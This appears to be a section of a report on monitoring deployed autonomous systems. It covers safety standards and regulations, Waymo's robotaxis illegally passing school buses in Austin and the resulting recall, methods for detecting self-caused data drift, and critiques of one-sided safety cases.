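| UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products | Keep the safety case current, and use indicators and field data to check its claims | Voluntary; third edition 2023 |
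| ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles | Watch vehicles in use for hazards that the design analysis missed, and reduce them | Voluntary; published 2022 |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | Monitor incidents that the system causes, report critical ones to the approval authority, and correct the fault | In force since January 2021 in countries that apply it |
| Draft UN rules for automated driving in general | Maintain a safety case and an audited safety management system; monitor and report in service | A working party approved them in January 2026 for a vote in June; rules adopted then would normally take effect in early 2027 |
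| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data for the system's lifetime; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Duties start in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 made the EU dates later than in the original act, according to the National Law Review.

UL 4600 does not set a pass mark, so one company could claim two blockages per 100,000 trips, another could claim 20, and both could follow the standard. ISO 21448 covers systems that are unsafe even though nothing in them has broken. It uses the term "functional insufficiency", which NHTSA applied in July 2026 to cars that obstruct emergency crews.

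The AI Act's monitoring duties mostly do not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, but they would apply to software that dispatches emergency services or decides who gets public benefits. Providers must report serious incidents, which involve outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. If dispatch software sent a fire engine to the wrong street and nobody was harmed, the reporting duty would not normally apply, so the provider would have to detect the error through its own monitoring plan.

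American federal law does not require a safety case for a driverless taxi, but a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall the product, and NHTSA can investigate whether a defect exists. Waymo's encounters with school buses in Texas tested that process.

### School buses in Austin

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. A news report prompted NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to open an evaluation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

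The Atlanta case also led the Austin school district to search the footage from its own buses. Bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the footage showed violations going back to the first week of classes in August. All 519 of the district's buses have had cameras since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Without the cameras, the district might have counted no violations despite the same hazard. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* notes that reports from Atlanta depended on someone noticing a violation as it happened. Austin's higher count is therefore weak evidence that its streets were more dangerous.

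Waymo found one cause in October and described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on to make room. The fault was in the system's reaction model, and it did harm by affecting another rule that had worked acceptably before.

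Waymo's monitoring detected an event on 22 September that engineers later recognised as the first known result of this fault. A safety committee approved a special update on 30 October, and the company installed it between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the event.

On 5 November Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They listed 19 violations, five of them after the assurance, and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. They concluded that the update was not working, but the last of the violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, three days before Waymo finished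 installing the update. The five violations show that Waymo gave its assurance too early, but they don't establish whether the update worked.

A district spokesperson said Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had paused operations, fixed the fault or planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software by then, so the filing did not change how the cars drove.

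### Settling the count

Published totals of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in Austin range from 12 to 24, mainly because they run to different dates. The district counted 19 violations by 14 November, 20 citations by 1 December and 24 by mid-January. The last four of those 24 happened on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Federal investigators know of another on 14 January, which makes 25. News reports in November 2026 still gave 19, the count from a year earlier.

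The figure of 12 comes from Waymo's recall filing and covers only citations that the company had linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. It therefore omits at least seven of the district's first 19 violations. The faulty release cannot explain the violation in the first week of classes, because most cars did not yet have that release. Waymo's update included other improvements around school buses, but the filing gives no cause for the remaining violations.

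Five or six violations happened between the end of the installation and 14 January, depending on when the twentieth violation took place. Excluding the holidays, that period was about five and a half school weeks, so at the autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week the district would have expected about eight. When eight are expected, six or fewer will occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement", and it may have been right, but there were not enough citations to confirm it.

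Waymo could have supported the statement with the number of times its cars had met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for that number on 3 December in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It would also help settle whether the cars do better than people. Waymo says they do, but by Koopman's rough calculation they are perhaps ten times worse. The district sees about 7,000 illegal passes a year. If Waymo's 24 passes covered the same period, they would be 0.3% of the total, and its cars would be doing better than people only if they made up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses.

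### A wrong answer from Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, described the 12 January violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle passed before a staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and one more vehicle followed, but nobody was hit.

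In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) writes that the passing vehicles prompted the car's query. The NTSB's own account gives the sequence of events but no reason for the query. These findings are preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

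On the preliminary facts, the November update could not have prevented this violation. The update stopped the car's software from putting a clear path ahead of the duty to wait, but in this case the software did wait, and a person released it. As with the San Francisco power cut, the company had fixed one cause of a hazard, and the same hazard recurred from another cause. NHTSA had identified this second cause almost six weeks earlier, when its request of 3 December asked when remote staff may let a car proceed past a stopped bus.

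Better staff training would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them. If cars sent staff 500 such questions a week, staff who were right 99.9% of the time would still make a mistake every two weeks on average. A second person could check each "No", although both might misread the same unclear picture. The car could also require stronger evidence for "No", for example by waiting until its own cameras no longer detect a stop arm, because a wrong "No" may send it towards a child, while a wrong "Yes" only delays an empty taxi.

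In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Of Austin's published violations, however, 19 came before the update and at most six after, so NHTSA either knows of at least 20 later incidents or counted only some of the early ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which summarises the filing, reports that it lists eight Austin citations and keeps the total confidential.

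Waymo says it has received no citations since March. At the autumn rate, it would have received around 30 in Austin alone over about 20 school weeks. A real improvement is therefore likely if the district is still reviewing footage and the cars still drive at the same hours. A safety case should record both conditions as assumptions, since citations would also stop if the district cancelled its camera contract.

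### Telling self-caused drift from outside change

Waymo's violations rose after the company changed its own software. An indicator can also move because the surroundings have changed, even if the software has not. Researchers call such a change in the data *concept drift*. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) separates performative drift, which a model's own predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, which has other causes. Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm for either kind but do not distinguish between them.

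Their method is a small experiment. Suppose a lender suspects that approving certain applicants attracts more people like them. For 1,000 applications, it approves everyone with above-average income and rejects the others, whatever its model recommends. For the next 1,000 it does the reverse, and keeps alternating. Within each period, the lender compares the last 100 applications with the first 100. If each group's share rises when the lender approves that group and falls when it doesn't, the approvals are influencing who applies. A recession would also change the mix of applicants, but those changes would not follow the lender's switches.

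In simulated data, the method found strong performative drift in nearly every run but often missed weak drift. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without performative drift, although the researchers had set the test's significance level at 1%. A standard detector that monitors a model's error rate missed performative drift every time, because self-fulfilling predictions need not increase the error. Drift can be detected only while people are still adapting to a model, because the data stop changing once they have fully adapted.

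Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested the method on three real datasets with artificial drift added. It worked on two but failed on credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Blocked fire engines are even rarer than that. The method has not been tested on natural drift, and it requires deliberately giving some people wrong answers. A robotaxi company could not, for example, alternate between stopping for school buses and passing them.

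The operator could alternate between two safe choices. For example, its idle cars might wait on one side of a fire station's street in randomly chosen months and on the other side in the remaining months. If crews changed their routes to match, the cars would have caused the change.

A company can rarely experiment on a whole school district's policy, so it has to compare places. If fire engines take three minutes longer to arrive than last year in a city with robotaxis, and two minutes longer in similar cities without them, an outside cause probably explains about two of the three extra minutes. Such comparisons work less well when institutions learn from one another. Austin searched its footage because of an incident in Atlanta, so Austin would not have been an undisturbed comparison for Atlanta.

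### Retrain, restrict, roll back or withdraw

Retraining on new data is appropriate when something outside the system causes the change, such as a new type of stop arm. It is riskier when the system itself has caused the change, because retraining can settle on a bad result or swing back and forth endlessly, as with the forecasts of safety violations. In that case, the company should first change the behavior that provoked the reaction.

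If a hazard began with a particular release, the company can go back to the previous one. Waymo could have considered this in October, since the fault had appeared only with the September software. But a rollback would have brought back any faults that the release had fixed, and it would have left the older school-bus violations unexplained. Restoring the old software also will not restore a school district's lost confidence in the company.

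Restricting the service makes sense when the hazard has a known time or place, even if nobody yet understands the cause. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Waymo restricted its service the same day to exclude places and weather with a high risk of such flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

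The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction. It would have cost more, because the requested hours total more than eight each school day and include both rush hours. Waymo could also argue that passengers would switch to human drivers, who crash more often. That is a serious argument against withdrawing from the whole city, but narrower measures were available. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid buses. After the December violations, when the known fault had supposedly been fixed and the remaining cause was unclear, the case for such a restriction was stronger than in November.

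Full withdrawal is appropriate when the company can neither explain nor confine a hazard that could do severe harm before the next attempted fix. This is difficult to decide during a dispute, so the safety case should state the trigger in advance. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes limits that automatically trigger escalation or rollback, with a governing body keeping the final decision, but this design has not been trialled. Koopman would like regulators to consider penalty points, like those for human drivers, so that repeated dangerous violations force a company to stop operating or exclude certain conditions. He also asks whether outsiders should take part in the decision. For school buses, the district has a good claim to take part because it holds the footage and its pupils bear the risk.

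### The one-sided argument

In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. They had left over 40% of the hazards open.

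Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this mistake because people whose task is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She prefers analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Waymo's public statements about Austin are not a safety case, but they have the same slant. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters every week and that none of the violations had involved a collision. Both statements may be true, but they don't explain why cars kept driving off while the stop arm was out.

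Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and keep them short enough for people to read. Developers could easily adopt the new name without changing how they work. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a more demanding approach, which requires developers to look for reasons why each claim might be false and record how they dealt with them. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University would measure confidence by the share of such doubts that the evidence has eliminated.

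A claim that cars wait for school buses might have had four doubts listed against it: the software may classify the car as being in the way, staff may misread the picture, other drivers passing the bus may influence the decision, and the company may never hear about a violation. The November update dealt with the first. A developer who recorded this as one doubt resolved out of four would have been slower to tell the district that the issue was resolved. But the list is easy to write in hindsight, and counting doubts gives a trivial one the same weight as a fatal one. A company could also raise its score by listing many doubts it knows it can eliminate.

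An independent reviewer can make the list of doubts harder to manipulate by adding to it, provided that the company cannot easily replace the reviewer. Publishing thresholds before release also helps, because a company that has promised to restrict its service at seven blockages cannot later decide that seven is acceptable without the public noticing.

People in the affected institution may see a reason for doubt before any engineer does. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin schools, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign. In early December he lent the company seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed. A parking-lot test could show whether the cars recognised the lights on each make of bus. But to reproduce what happened in January, Waymo would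 also have needed other drivers passing the bus and a remote assistant who gave the wrong answer.
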